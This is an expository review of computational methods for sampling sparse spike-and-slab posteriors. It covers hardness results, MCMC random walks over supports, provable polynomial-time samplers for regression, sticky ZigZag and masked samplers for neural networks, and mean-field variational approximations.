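Montanari and Wu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Posterior Sampling for Sparse Linear Regression via Measure Decomposition*, state that sampling from the spike-and-slab posterior is NP-hard in general. They argue in a short remark that, if the slab is uniform between −M and M, a sampler could be used to solve minimum-cardinality regression, the problem of fitting the outputs to a given accuracy with as few inputs as possible. Natarajan proved in 1995 that this problem is NP-hard.

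A sampler would solve this problem because we can choose the noise variance and w freely. If the noise variance is tiny, supports that don't fit the outputs get almost no posterior probability. If w is also small, but not so small that it outweighs the penalty for a misfit, the smallest supports that fit get nearly all the probability. A single draw from the posterior is then very likely to give one of them.

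To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose that 30 data points all have output 1, and that each input equals 1 on exactly three of them and 0 on the rest. Ten inputs can fit the outputs perfectly only if their triples cover each data point exactly once. Finding ten such triples among hundreds of candidates is an instance of a classic NP-complete problem, and every known method needs something like exhaustive search on the problem's worst instances.

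So unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms, no sampler is fast for every X and y. That is a weaker conclusion than it sounds:

- The hard instances have inputs that fit together like puzzle pieces, and almost no noise. Inputs measured in an experiment, or drawn at random, do not usually look like this.
- The same theorem applies to finding the best sparse fit, and this has not stopped anyone. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection*, recount, Natarajan's result led to a large literature on fast methods such as the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. Those methods provably work when the inputs are close to uncorrelated.
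- Replacing the point mass by a narrow continuous spike does not obviously help. If the spike is narrow enough, the posterior is practically the same and the reduction should still go through. Montanari and Wu add that, in the noisy high-dimensional setting they study, they know of no earlier sampler with guarantees for the continuous versions either.

A worst-case theorem therefore cannot by itself justify switching priors, because users care about how samplers behave on more ordinary data.

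### Random walks over supports

The oldest approach to sampling is a random walk from one support to another. Yang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015), in *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, analyse a simple version. At each step, with probability one half, the walk picks an input at random and proposes to add it if it is absent or drop it if it is present. Otherwise, it proposes to swap an input in the support for one outside. It then accepts or rejects the move by the usual MCMC rule, using the ratio of the two supports' posterior weights.

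The mixing time is measured from the worst possible starting point. Mixing is rapid if this time grows at most polynomially in n and d, and slow if it grows exponentially.

Their model differs a little from the one above. The slab's covariance is g times the sampling covariance of the least-squares estimate, which gives ω(S) a simple form even when the noise variance is unknown. Each extra input lowers the prior probability of a support by a factor d^κ, with κ a positive constant, and supports with more than s₀ inputs have probability zero. They prove that the mixing time is at most of order

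$$d\,s_0^2\,n\log d$$

under conditions on the inputs and on the signal. No small group of inputs may be nearly redundant, and the signal must be clearly strong or clearly weak. In the strong case every nonzero coefficient exceeds a constant times σ√(log d / n). In the weak case the inputs together explain so little that the empty support wins.

The bound is polynomial even though the number of supports is exponential, which was a real advance. In both cases, however, the posterior puts all but about 1/d of its probability on a single support, so the theorem guarantees fast sampling only where there is hardly any uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues make the same criticism in their 2025 paper, and point out that people want a posterior over supports for the situation in between, where some coefficients are barely large enough to detect above the noise.

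Yang and colleagues' simulations give some idea of that middle ground. They used 10 nonzero coefficients, n of 500 or 1,000 and d of 1,000 or 5,000, and ran six walks on each of 20 data sets per setting. With independent inputs, all the walks agreed within 20d steps at every signal strength. With correlated inputs (0.37 between neighbours, falling with distance), the walks converged poorly at medium signal strength when n was 500, but well when n was 1,000. Yang and colleagues suspect that mixing is truly slow somewhere in this region but have not proved it.

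The simulations also show how loose the theory is. With n = 500, d = 1,000 and s₀ = 100, the expression for the mixing time is about 3 × 10^10 even without its constants, but with a strong signal the walks typically settled within 3,000 steps. The theorem does not apply there, since its conditions require n to exceed 128 s₀ log d, or about 88,000. A user has no guarantee of fast mixing in such a case, but the walk may still settle quickly.

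### Two kinds of trap

Good statistical behaviour does not ensure fast mixing. Yang and colleagues show this with an example in which the outputs are pure noise, there are as many inputs as data points, and the cap s₀ is removed. The posterior is consistent, because it concentrates on the empty support, which is the correct one, but the mixing time is exponential.

The walk can get stuck at the support that contains every input. When n = d, this support fits the noise perfectly. Dropping any one input makes the fit imperfect, and because the slab is very wide, the posterior weight then falls sharply. By their formula, with n = d = 100, g = 10^8 and κ = 1, the walk accepts a proposal to drop a typical input with probability of about 10^−294, so a walk that starts with all the inputs in the model will in practice never leave that state.

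However, the full support is at most 10^−200 times as probable as the empty one. A walk that starts from the empty support will in practice never reach it, and missing it has a negligible effect on the results. The mixing time is exponential because it is measured from the worst starting point, and capping the size of the support removes the problem. *Approximate spectral gaps for Markov chains mixing times in high dimensions* (Atchadé, 2019) develops this observation into a theory that ignores regions of negligible probability. It uses the theory to prove that a sampler with two Gaussians in place of the spike and slab mixes in polynomial time from a good start.

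Other traps do matter. Suppose the puzzle with 30 data points has two solutions of ten inputs each, which share no input and cannot be exchanged a few inputs at a time. By symmetry, each has posterior probability of about one half. To move between them without passing through supports that fit badly, the walk has to add nine of the new inputs before it can start to remove the old ones. If w = 0.01, each extra input lowers the posterior probability by a factor of about 100, so the supports on the way are less than 10^−18 times as probable as the two solutions. The walk would need something like 10^18 steps to cross. Until then, it would give ten inputs an estimated inclusion probability of one, when the true value is one half. Yang and colleagues' condition on the inputs excludes this case, because the twenty inputs are exactly redundant.

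*Dimension-Free Mixing for High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies samplers that aim to speed up the walk by computing the posterior weight of every neighbouring support and favouring proposals with higher weight. Each step takes more computation, by a factor proportional to d, so these samplers are faster overall only if they need few enough steps to make up for it.

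The informed walk can get stuck. The rule for accepting a move corrects for uneven proposals, so it depends on how likely the walk would be to propose the reverse move. Suppose two inputs both matter and the walk, at the empty support, proposes adding the first. From there it would almost always propose adding the second and almost never propose removing the first, so the rule rejects the move. Zhou and colleagues construct a case with two negatively correlated inputs in which the informed walk stays at the empty support for a number of steps exponential in n, while the plain walk mixes rapidly.

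They fix this by bounding the preferences from above and below, so that no neighbour is too unlikely to be proposed. Under Yang and colleagues' assumptions, the resulting sampler's mixing time does not depend on d, which is enough to make up for the extra computation in each step. The result still relies on assumptions under which one support dominates the posterior. They also applied the sampler to genetic data on glaucoma and found five variants associated with a measure of the optic nerve.

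### Sampling when the support is uncertain

Montanari and Wu developed a polynomial-time sampler for cases where the posterior spreads over many supports. The sampler adds a helper variable that makes the coefficients independent.

The likelihood ties the coefficients together through a single term in its exponent, −½θᵀ(XᵀX/σ²)θ. Choose a constant c larger than the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/σ², and let B = cI − XᵀX/σ². The troublesome term is then −(c/2)‖θ‖² + ½θᵀBθ. The first part treats each coefficient separately. For the second there is a standard identity, in which u is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance B:

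$$e^{\frac12\theta^\top B\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[e^{u^\top\theta}\right]$$

The right-hand side contains θ only in the exponent uᵀθ, which is a sum with one term per coefficient. So given u, the posterior of θ splits into d separate problems with one coefficient each, and each has an exact spike at zero. The sampler draws u first, then the coefficients.

The hard part is now sampling u, a continuous variable with an ordinary density. If that density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, it has a single peak, and gradient-based methods such as HMC are provably fast. So exact zeros and gradient-based sampling are compatible here, although the supposed conflict between them is one of the main reasons for using continuous priors.

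Montanari and Wu prove that the density of u is log-concave with high probability if n/d exceeds a constant that depends on w and the slab. The rows of X must be independent, with uncorrelated entries of equal variance and no heavy tails. The signal and the noise must be of comparable size, and the slab must be symmetric and log-concave, which allows the Gaussian and the Laplace but not the heavier-tailed Student distributions. Given the noise level, a user can check the key inequality from X alone. When the inequality fails, the density of u is no longer guaranteed to have one peak, and the proof for the method no longer applies.

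They also tested the sampler on an example with 20 data points and 10 inputs, small enough to list all 1,024 supports. Its draws closely matched the exact posterior of every coefficient. The theorem needs the number of data points n to grow in proportion to the number of inputs d, but sparse models are most useful when n is far smaller than d.

### Fewer data points than inputs

Kumar and colleagues removed that requirement in 2025. Their result holds at any noise level when n exceeds about k³ times a power of log d, which can be much smaller than d. Allowing any noise level is an important difference from the results on random walks because, as Chen and colleagues note, the posterior spreads over a number of supports that grows like d^(ck), for some constant c, when the noise is about as large as the coefficients.

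The method relies on restricted isometry, the property that X_SᵀX_S is close to the identity for every small set S of inputs. Random inputs have this property with high probability when n is large enough. Under restricted isometry, the regression resembles the model with one observation per coefficient, for which fast exact sampling was already known. The sampler uses this resemblance in four steps.

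1. It computes an ordinary sparse estimate of θ that is accurate in every coordinate, and keeps the set T of inputs whose estimated coefficients stand well clear of the noise. Almost every draw from the posterior includes these inputs.
2. It subtracts the estimated contribution of T from the data. The ratio of ω for two supports that both contain T can be rewritten exactly in terms of what is left.
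3. It replaces X_SᵀX_S by the identity in the rewritten weights. The approximate weights are then products with one factor per coefficient, and the sampler can draw a support from them quickly.
4. It accepts the proposed support with a probability proportional to the ratio of the true weight to the approximate one, and otherwise tries again. This rejection step turns draws from the approximation into draws from the true posterior.

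The second step is crucial because approximation errors are exponentiated. If the exponent in ω(S) is 1,000 and the identity approximation is off by 1%, the weight is wrong by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and the rejection step would reject nearly every proposal. If the subtraction reduces the exponent to 10, the same 1% error changes the weight by a factor of only 1.1.

A second version by Kumar and colleagues needs about k⁵ data points but runs in time roughly proportional to nd, the time it takes to read the data. The k³ version originally took about n²d^1.5 operations because its first step used the Lasso. Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an equally accurate estimate that can be computed in nearly linear time.

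In September 2026 the requirement fell again. Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *High-Magnetization Sampling at Low Temperatures*, sample the same posterior in polynomial time, at any noise level, once n exceeds a constant times

$$k^{1.5}\log^2 d+k\log^3 d$$

The title refers to models of magnets, in which each of d atoms points up or down. A configuration with few atoms pointing up corresponds to a small support, and the same tools apply to both. The basic walk keeps the size of the support fixed. At each step it drops a random element and adds one back, chosen with probability proportional to the weight of the resulting support. This walk mixes quickly if, for every way of fixing all but two elements of the support, the choices of the last two are nearly independent, with a dependence of order 1/k. A further step combines the samplers for different sizes.

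For k = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the improvement from k³ to k^1.5 reduces the number of measurements from 1,000,000 to 1,000. The logarithms are not small, though, so the table includes them, with d = 1,000,000 and all constants set to one. Its first row gives the number of data points at which fast algorithms can already estimate a sparse θ accurately.

| Condition on n | k = 10 | k = 100 |
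|---|---|---|
| Estimating θ: k log d | 140 | 1,400 |
| Sampling, 2026: k^1.5 log² d + k log³ d | 32,000 | 450,000 |
| Sampling, Montanari and Wu: d | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sampling, 2025: k³ log³ d | 2,600,000 | 2,600,000,000 |

At this size, the 2025 theorem requires more data points than inputs even for k = 10, so it adds to Montanari and Wu's result mainly for much larger d or smaller k. The 2026 theorem requires fewer than d data points in both columns. For k = 100 its second term is larger, so most of the remaining data requirement comes from the logarithms. The true constants are unknown and could change any of the sampling rows considerably.

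It is not known whether a polynomial-time sampler exists when n is of order k log d. Kumar and colleagues think the power 1.5 is inherent to their approach, so closing the gap would probably take a different one. Nobody has shown that the gap cannot be closed, and the NP-hardness argument does not address random inputs.

### The conditions on the data

These results depend on three conditions. The first is that the data come from the model. In both papers, Kumar and colleagues draw the true coefficients from the prior, with the correct w and a known noise variance, and their guarantee holds for most data sets generated this way. It does not cover real data with a few effects far larger than a Gaussian slab would produce. Montanari and Wu's result is less affected by this limitation because their condition does not involve the outputs, but they also hold w and the noise variance fixed.

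The computational guarantees also depend on the slab, and when data points are scarce they are currently weaker for the Laplace slab, which has the best statistical theory. Its tails are heavy enough for Castillo and van der Vaart's theorem, but Kumar and colleagues have a guarantee for it only if the noise is below about 1/k. For k = 100 and coefficients of size one, that means noise of at most about 1%, up to a constant. They attribute this limit to a technical obstacle in the proof and think it may be possible to remove it.

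The condition on the inputs is the most restrictive in practice. All the polynomial-time samplers for uncertain supports assume inputs that are close to uncorrelated, but nearby genetic variants on a chromosome are strongly correlated, and so are neighbouring pixels. Yang and colleagues' walks slowed down on data with far milder correlation. Nobody has proved that sampling is fast for strongly correlated inputs, and the existing hardness proofs cover only the worst case, so a user has to run several walks from different starting points and see whether they agree. In neural networks, the correlations between hidden units also change as the weights change, and ω(S) no longer has a formula.

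## Sampling sparse neural networks with weights exactly at zero

The random walks over supports in linear regression compute the ratio of two values of ω(S), the posterior weight of a support S, at every move. In a neural network, ω(S) is the prior probability of S times an integral of the likelihood over all values of the nonzero weights. This integral has no closed form, and estimating it for one support is about as hard as sampling from the posterior of a network with that fixed structure. A walk over supports would require a new estimate at every step.

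Listing every support is also infeasible, even for the small house-price network. Arnstad and colleagues put the spike-and-slab prior on only the 700 weights among its 752 parameters, exempting the biases (the constants that units add to their sums) and the noise level. That leaves about 5 × 10^210 supports, compared with about 10^226 if the prior covered all 752 parameters.

### What the spike adds, and what any prior faces

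The usual way to avoid the integral is to sample the values of the nonzero weights along with the support. When the walk switches a weight on, it also draws a value for it, then accepts or rejects the whole move using the likelihood at that value. Statisticians call this reversible-jump MCMC. According to *Bayesian neural networks and dimensionality reduction* (2020), researchers applied it to small networks around the year 2000, and little development followed. One likely obstacle is that the drawn values rarely fit the data. If the data determine a weight to within 0.01 and the walk draws from a standard Gaussian slab, fewer than one draw in a hundred falls in the right range.

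The spike also rules out HMC, because a point mass has no gradient. A weight that follows a smooth path through zero equals zero only for an instant, whereas a weight with an inclusion probability of 0.1 should equal zero 90% of the time.

Other difficulties have nothing to do with exact zeros. A layer of 50 units has 50! equivalent orderings. With tanh units, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the number of copies by 2^50, to about 3 × 10^79. The posterior also has peaks that correspond to different functions. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, note that sampling the weights of a network is NP-hard in general, and their setting has no spike. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*,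 found that chains fail to converge to the posterior of the weights, although their averaged predictions can still be accurate.

The copies also mean that inclusion probabilities can show which inputs matter, but not which hidden unit uses them. The prior treats all units in a layer alike, so under the exact posterior the 50 weights that leave a given input all have the same inclusion probability. If a sampler gives different estimates for them, it has stayed near one copy.

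Each step also requires a lot of computation. In linear regression, a sampler can compute the summaries XᵀX and Xᵀy once and then run without using the raw data again. A neural network has no such summary, so each exact gradient requires a pass through all n training examples, or 60,000 images for the MNIST handwritten digits.

A continuous prior would not remove the copies, the separate peaks or the passes over the data. Even the gradient it provides may not be very useful. Bierkens, Grazzi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sticky PDMP samplers for sparse and local inference problems* that generic gradient-based samplers would do poorly on sharply peaked priors such as the horseshoe, because the gradient explodes near zero.

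Another option is to change the model. Piccioli and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to the input and output of every unit and treat the noisy values as extra unknowns. Given those values, the weights into each unit are the coefficients of a linear regression, which the sampler can draw exactly. They used Gaussian priors, but a spike-and-slab prior would turn each of these steps into the regression problem of the previous section. The method must store about 61 million extra numbers for a network with 512 hidden units and 60,000 training images, and it samples the posterior of the noisier model instead of the original one.

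### Switching off whole units

*Masked Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of on-off decisions by switching off hidden units instead of single weights. Each hidden unit has a mask, 0 or 1, that multiplies its output. Its network for the house-price data has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, so it has 2,000 masks but about a million weights.

The prior probability of having s active units in a layer is proportional to

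$$e^{-(\lambda\log n)^5 s^2}$$

where λ is a constant that the user chooses. All sets of s units are equally likely, and the weights have a heavy-tailed prior such as a Cauchy distribution. Kong and colleagues prove that the posterior contracts at the near-minimax rate without knowledge of the function's smoothness, much as Polson and Ročková did for single weights. The theorem allows any positive λ, but the choice makes an enormous difference in practice. With 1,000 data points, an eleventh active unit lowers a layer's prior probability by a factor of 27 if λ = 0.1, and by a factor of e^330,000 if λ = 1.

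A masked unit keeps its weights, although they no longer affect the output. The number of parameters therefore never changes, and the sampler can compare two sets of masks at the current weights without any integral. It alternates between two kinds of update:

1. With the masks fixed, the weights have an ordinary density, so HMC or a cheaper gradient-based method can update them.
2. With the weights fixed, the sampler tosses a coin to decide whether to switch some units off or on, draws how many, and accepts or rejects the change by the usual MCMC rule.

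An ideal proposal for which units to switch on or off would compute the posterior for every possible change, but that takes thousands of passes over the data per step. Kong and colleagues instead temporarily treat the masks as continuous and compute the gradient of the log posterior with respect to them, which takes one forward and one backward pass. When the sampler switches units off, it favours those with a gradient close to zero, since the fit depends least on them. It picks units to switch on at random, because the weights of inactive units all follow the prior and nothing distinguishes one such unit from another.

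That second choice is the weak point, because a revived unit starts at full strength with random weights. It will usually worsen a good fit, so the sampler will reject the move. Kong and colleagues compared nine combinations of selection rules and found that theirs removed surplus units fastest early in the run. This shows that the sampler prunes quickly, but not that it later adds and removes units in the right proportions.

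In an experiment with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, the masked network's 95% intervals covered 95.3% of new points, while a dense Bayesian network of the same size gave intervals that were too wide and covered 98.6%. On four small regression data sets, the masked network had the lowest average error. For house prices, its typical error was 2.90, compared with 3.41 for the dense network. However, the dense networks of Arnstad and colleagues, with only 50 hidden units, reached 2.86 on different splits of the same data. The masks may therefore mostly undo the harm of starting with a network that is far too wide. Kong and colleagues describe the method as a way to find the right width from the data.

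They also applied masks to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The masked version classified 93.2% of test images correctly with 3.5% of the parameters, while a group of separately trained and pruned networks reached 92.6% with 12.8% of the parameters. This is good evidence for compression, but it is weak evidence about the posterior because the sampler computed gradients on random subsets of the images, which biases the draws, and each prediction averaged only five networks.

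Masks on hidden units leave every connection between two active units nonzero and, because the inputs have no masks, give no posterior inclusion probability for an input. A spike-and-slab prior can be used for both purposes, removing individual connections and selecting inputs.

### Freezing weights at zero

Bierkens and colleagues found a way to set individual weights to exactly zero without guessing values for them. Their sampler follows a continuous path, like HMC, but a weight that reaches zero stays there for a while. Arnstad and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in October 2026 and found the sticky ZigZag version most reliable.

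Without the sticking, the ZigZag sampler works as follows. Each weight has a velocity of +1 or −1 and moves in a straight line at that speed. Let U(θ) be the negative log of the likelihood times the prior, so that low U means high posterior probability. At random moments, weight j reverses its direction, at the rate

$$\lambda_j=\max\left(v_j\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial\theta_j},\,0\right)$$

where v_j is its velocity. While its motion lowers U, the weight never turns back. While its motion raises U, it turns back at a rate equal to the slope.

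A single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior shows why this gives the right distribution. With U = θ²/2, a weight moving away from zero turns back at rate |θ|, so it reaches x with probability e^(−x²/2). Because the weight moves at constant speed, the time it spends near x is proportional to this probability, which is the Gaussian density up to a constant.

Bierkens and colleagues add one rule. When a weight reaches zero, it freezes there for a random, exponentially distributed time, and then thaws and continues with its old velocity. The thawing rate is

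$$\kappa=\frac{w\,g(0)}{1-w}$$

where g is the slab. With a standard Gaussian slab, g(0) is 0.399, and with w = 0.1 the rate is about 0.044. A weight then stays frozen for about 23 time units on average.

We can check this rate by hand. Without data, a trip away from zero and back takes 1/g(0) = 2.5 time units on average, so the weight spends 2.5 out of every 25 time units away from zero, the required 10%. With the observation y = 4 from the one-weight example, the thawing rate stays the same, so the weight still spends about 23 time units at zero between trips. The trips last much longer, because the likelihood pulls the weight towards 4. A trip that starts upwards lasts about 193 time units on average and one that starts downwards about half a unit, for an overall average of 97. The share of time away from zero is 97/(97 + 23) = 0.81, which matches the inclusion probability from the exact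 formula.

With many weights, the sampler repeats these steps:

1. It works out when the next moving weight will reach zero and when the next frozen weight will thaw. The straight-line motion and the thawing clocks fix both times in advance.
2. It draws the random time of the next reversal.
3. It moves all the active weights in straight lines to whichever of these events comes first.
4. It then freezes a weight, thaws one or reverses one. If the event is a reversal, it picks the weight with probability proportional to λ_j.

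The share of time a weight spends frozen estimates its posterior probability of being zero. For predictions, Arnstad and colleagues discard the first fifth of the path and take the network's weights at 4,000 random times from the rest. The weights at the events would be poor samples, because events cluster in the tails of the posterior, where reversals are frequent.

The advantage over reversible jumps and masks is that a thawed weight grows gradually from zero, so the network's output also changes gradually. The sampler never rejects the move. If the weight makes the fit worse, U rises and the weight soon reverses direction.

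### The bound on the reversal rate

The hard step is drawing the time of the next reversal, because the reversal rate changes along the path and has no simple formula in a network. The sampler uses a standard method called thinning. It finds a constant upper bound on the total rate over a short window of time, proposes reversals at that constant rate, and accepts each one with probability equal to the total rate at that moment divided by the bound. The result is exact as long as the bound holds throughout the window.

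Arnstad and colleagues compute the constant from the rate and its slope at each end of the window. They draw the two tangent lines and take the largest of the two end values and the height where the tangents cross. If the rate curves the same way throughout the window, this is an upper bound. In a neural network the rate can switch from curving upwards to curving downwards within a window, and then the bound can fail. The sampler checks the bound only when it proposes a reversal, so it can miss a failure elsewhere. Arnstad and colleagues detected no failures in their small regression runs, but they cannot verify the bounds.

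Each reversal requires about four gradients over the full data set, and each freeze or thaw about two. For simpler models, samplers of this kind use one random data point at a time instead, which introduces no bias if the bound holds for every data point's rate. No such bound is available for neural networks. *Stochastic Gradient Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) avoids bounds by dividing time into small steps and holding the rates constant within each one. Its sticky ZigZag uses one random data point per step, which introduces an error roughly proportional to the step size.

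Arnstad and colleagues also tested their samplers on a linear regression with 20 inputs, 200 data points and five nonzero coefficients, for which a standard regression sampler gives a reliable reference. The inclusion probabilities matched the reference to within random error for most coefficients, and the deviations had no trend. A mistake in the method or the code is therefore unlikely, though the regression test does not test the bounds on a network.

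### Results on curves and digits

The first network experiments fit four curves with one input, using a hidden layer of 100 tanh units and w = 0.1. One curve is nearly flat apart from a sharp bump, one adds a fast oscillation to a slow one, one is a cubic, and one has no training points in the middle of its range. The table compares the typical error on new points with that of NUTS, the self-tuning version of HMC, run on a dense network with the same Gaussian as its prior.

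| Curve | Noise | Dense network, NUTS | Sticky ZigZag | Weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bump | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 87% |
| Two oscillations | 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.123 | 84% |
| Cubic | 3 | 4.12 | 4.37 | 87% |
| Gap in the data | 0.1 | 0.214 | 0.196 | 86% |

On the first curve, the dense networks followed spurious wiggles on the flat parts, while the sparse ones stayed flat. Noise alone accounts for an error of about 0.1, and the remaining error, in the fitted curve itself, was roughly a quarter lower for the sparse networks (0.043 versus 0.057). The sparse networks did worse on the oscillations and the cubic, which have no flat parts. On the curve with a gap, the sparse network had the smaller error but gave the test points a lower probability, so its stated uncertainty was worse. Each entry comes from a single run, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

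The largest experiment classifies MNIST handwritten digits with w = 0.05. One network is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 269,000 weights. The other is LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, which applies the same few filters at every position in the image. The sticky ZigZag put 98% of the weights at zero in the fully connected network and 92% in LeNet-5. Every sampler's accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary training.

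Most of these zeros came from pruning before sampling, however. Arnstad and colleagues first trained each network in the ordinary way, with a penalty from the Gaussian slab, and then set to zero every weight they could remove without much loss of accuracy. This removed 91% of the weights in the fully connected network and 89% in LeNet-5, and the sampler started from these pruned networks. The table gives the results for the fully connected network. Calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

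| Fully connected network | Weights at zero | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 98.4% | 1.17 |
| Pruned network, the sampler's starting point | 91% | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Dense ZigZag | none | 97.6% | 0.65 |
| Sticky ZigZag | 98% | 98.0% | 1.64 |

The sticky ZigZag was more accurate than the dense ZigZag but had the worst calibration of the four. On both networks, the pruned starting point, a single network with no posterior, beat the sticky ZigZag on accuracy, calibration and the two other measures that Arnstad and colleagues report. This experiment therefore does not show that sparse Bayesian networks improve uncertainty estimates enough to justify the extra computation.

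The sparse network did, however, do better than the dense one in the test with noisy images described earlier. The dense network's first-layer weights look like random noise, whereas the sparse network's nonzero weights form shapes like pen strokes. The dense and sparse versions of LeNet-5 were about equally robust. This fits the explanation that the first dense network did worse because of weights attached to pixels that are always black, since LeNet-5's filters move across the whole image and have no such weights.

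The MNIST runs had a million events each, fewer than four per weight in the fully connected network, and took about 16 hours. Arnstad and colleagues did not expect them to converge. To save time, they computed the gradients on random batches of 1,024 images, which makes the sampler approximate. The fully connected network also uses ReLU units, whose slope jumps, so the tangent bound is not guaranteed to hold for that network.

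Even on the smaller networks, each run starts from a trained network and explores the posterior around it, so it is unlikely to visit several peaks. On the house-price networks, the ZigZag needs many more gradient evaluations than NUTS for the same amount of information. Arnstad and colleagues think the simplest improvement would be to let the weights move at different speeds. At present they all move at speed one, although the posterior confines some to a much narrower range than others.

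### A polynomial-time guarantee for one hidden layer

None of these samplers has been proved to reach a network's posterior in reasonable time. The closest result, from McDonald and Barron (2024) in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, is for networks with one hidden layer. It extends the idea behind Montanari and Wu's regression sampler, which is to add helper variables that turn a difficult posterior into densities with a single peak.

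Their network has K hidden units with p inputs each, so it has d = Kp weights. The outer weights, which combine the units into the output, are fixed, with equal sizes and chosen signs. The prior on each unit's input weights is uniform over all settings whose absolute values sum to at most one. This prior makes typical weights small when p is large, but never exactly zero. The posterior may also be tempered by raising the likelihood to a power β.

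The posterior has many peaks because the activation function is curved, which makes the log posterior curve upwards in places. McDonald and Barron introduce a helper variable for each pair of data point and hidden unit, equal to the unit's weighted sum for that data point plus Gaussian noise. Conditioning on all the helpers adds a downward-curving quadratic term to the log density of the weights. If the noise is small enough, this term outweighs the upward curvature everywhere, so the conditional density of the weights is log-concave.

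The sampler still has to draw the helpers first, and their own density must also be log-concave for this to be fast. McDonald and Barron show that it is if the weighted sums vary little once the helpers are fixed. With many inputs and small weights the prior alone nearly ensures this. Their condition is

$$d\ \ge\ C(\beta n)^2$$

together with an upper limit on K of roughly βn divided by a logarithm. The sampler then draws the helpers, draws the weights given the helpers, and obtains an exact posterior draw up to the accuracy of the two log-concave samplers, both of which run in polynomial time.

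The condition requires a network far larger than the data set. Even if the outputs, the activation function and its derivatives are all at most one in size, the constant C is several hundred. With 1,000 data points and β = 1, the network needs several hundred million weights but can have at most about 40 hidden units, so each unit needs more than ten million inputs. McDonald and Barron suggest repeating the input columns to reach this size. The network can still represent the same functions, but the prior for the total weight on each original input gets narrower as the number of copies grows. The posterior therefore becomes easy to sample partly because the prior leaves less to learn from the data. Lowering β also helps, but each data point then counts as only a fraction of one.

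The true requirement may be much milder, as McDonald and Barron conjecture that d need only grow in proportion to βn. They calculate that the constant would then also be much smaller, about four under the same assumptions, so 1,000 data points would need only about 4,000 weights. Their earlier *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024) builds the network one hidden unit at a time, fitting each unit to what the previous ones left unexplained. It gives a complete proof for that procedure under a sufficiently narrow Gaussian prior.

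The proof also covers other priors on the same set of weights if they are log-concave and no more spread out than the uniform one. This excludes the spike-and-slab prior, which has no density at zero. It also excludes the horseshoe, the best-known continuous alternative, because its log density curves upwards on both sides of zero. The theorem therefore does not show that the horseshoe is easier to sample than the spike-and-slab.

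McDonald and Barron also consider a version of the prior with exact zeros, in which every weight is a multiple of 1/M for some whole number M. Since the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights sum to at most one, at most M of them are nonzero. McDonald's doctoral thesis bounds the prediction error for this prior, but the argument works only if M times K is much smaller than n. The proof of fast sampling also extends to this prior, but only if M is much larger than n. With 10,000 data points, 100,000 inputs and all constants set to one, the error bound uses about five units with at most five nonzero weights each, whereas the proof of fast sampling needs M to be well above 10,000. McDonald and Barron report that they could not get both guarantees at once.

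## Variational approximations to the spike-and-slab posterior

Variational inference is faster than these samplers and searches a family of distributions to approximate the posterior. For a spike-and-slab prior, the usual family has the same form as the prior, so its draws also contain exact zeros.

### Three numbers per weight

The prior gives every weight the same inclusion probability w and the same slab. The approximating distribution q gives weight j its own inclusion probability a_j, and a Gaussian with its own mean m_j and variance s_j² for when it is not zero:

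$$q(\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}\left[(1-a_j)\,\delta_0(\theta_j)+a_j\,N(\theta_j;\,m_j,\,s_j^2)\right]$$

This mean-field family describes the 752-weight network with 2,256 numbers instead of a probability for each of 10^226 supports. Hubin and Storvik (2023), in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty*, applied the family to neural networks, borrowing it from regression methods for genetic data. They call the result a latent binary Bayesian neural network because each weight has a hidden on-off variable. *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) still uses the family for regression but changes the measure of closeness to the posterior.

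Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D\mid\theta)\right]-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{KL}(q_j\,\|\,p_j)$$

The first term is the average log-likelihood of networks drawn from q, and the second charges each weight for departing from its prior p_j. This objective equals the log evidence minus the divergence of q from the posterior, so maximising it brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows. For a Gaussian slab with variance v, the charge for one weight has a formula (subscripts dropped):

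$$a\log\frac{a}{w}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-w}+\frac{a}{2}\left(\frac{s^2+m^2}{v}-1+\log\frac{v}{s^2}\right)$$

The first two terms are the KL divergence for whether the weight is zero or nonzero. With w = 0.1, they add up to 0.11 for a weight that is certainly zero and 2.30 for one that is certainly nonzero. The last term is the KL divergence for the weight's value when it is nonzero, multiplied by a, the probability that it is nonzero. In the one-weight example at y = 4, the posterior has a = 0.81, m = 2 and s² = 1/2, and the total KL divergence is 3.1.

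That posterior belongs to the family, so the approximation is exact. The same holds for a regression with uncorrelated inputs if w and the noise variance are known. The family's error comes entirely from dependence between weights.

### Gradients through an on-off variable

Each training step draws a network from q, computes the loss on a random batch of data, and adjusts the 3d numbers using the gradient of that loss. The gradient is easy to compute for the Gaussian part because the weight can be written as m + sε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian, and this changes smoothly with m and s.

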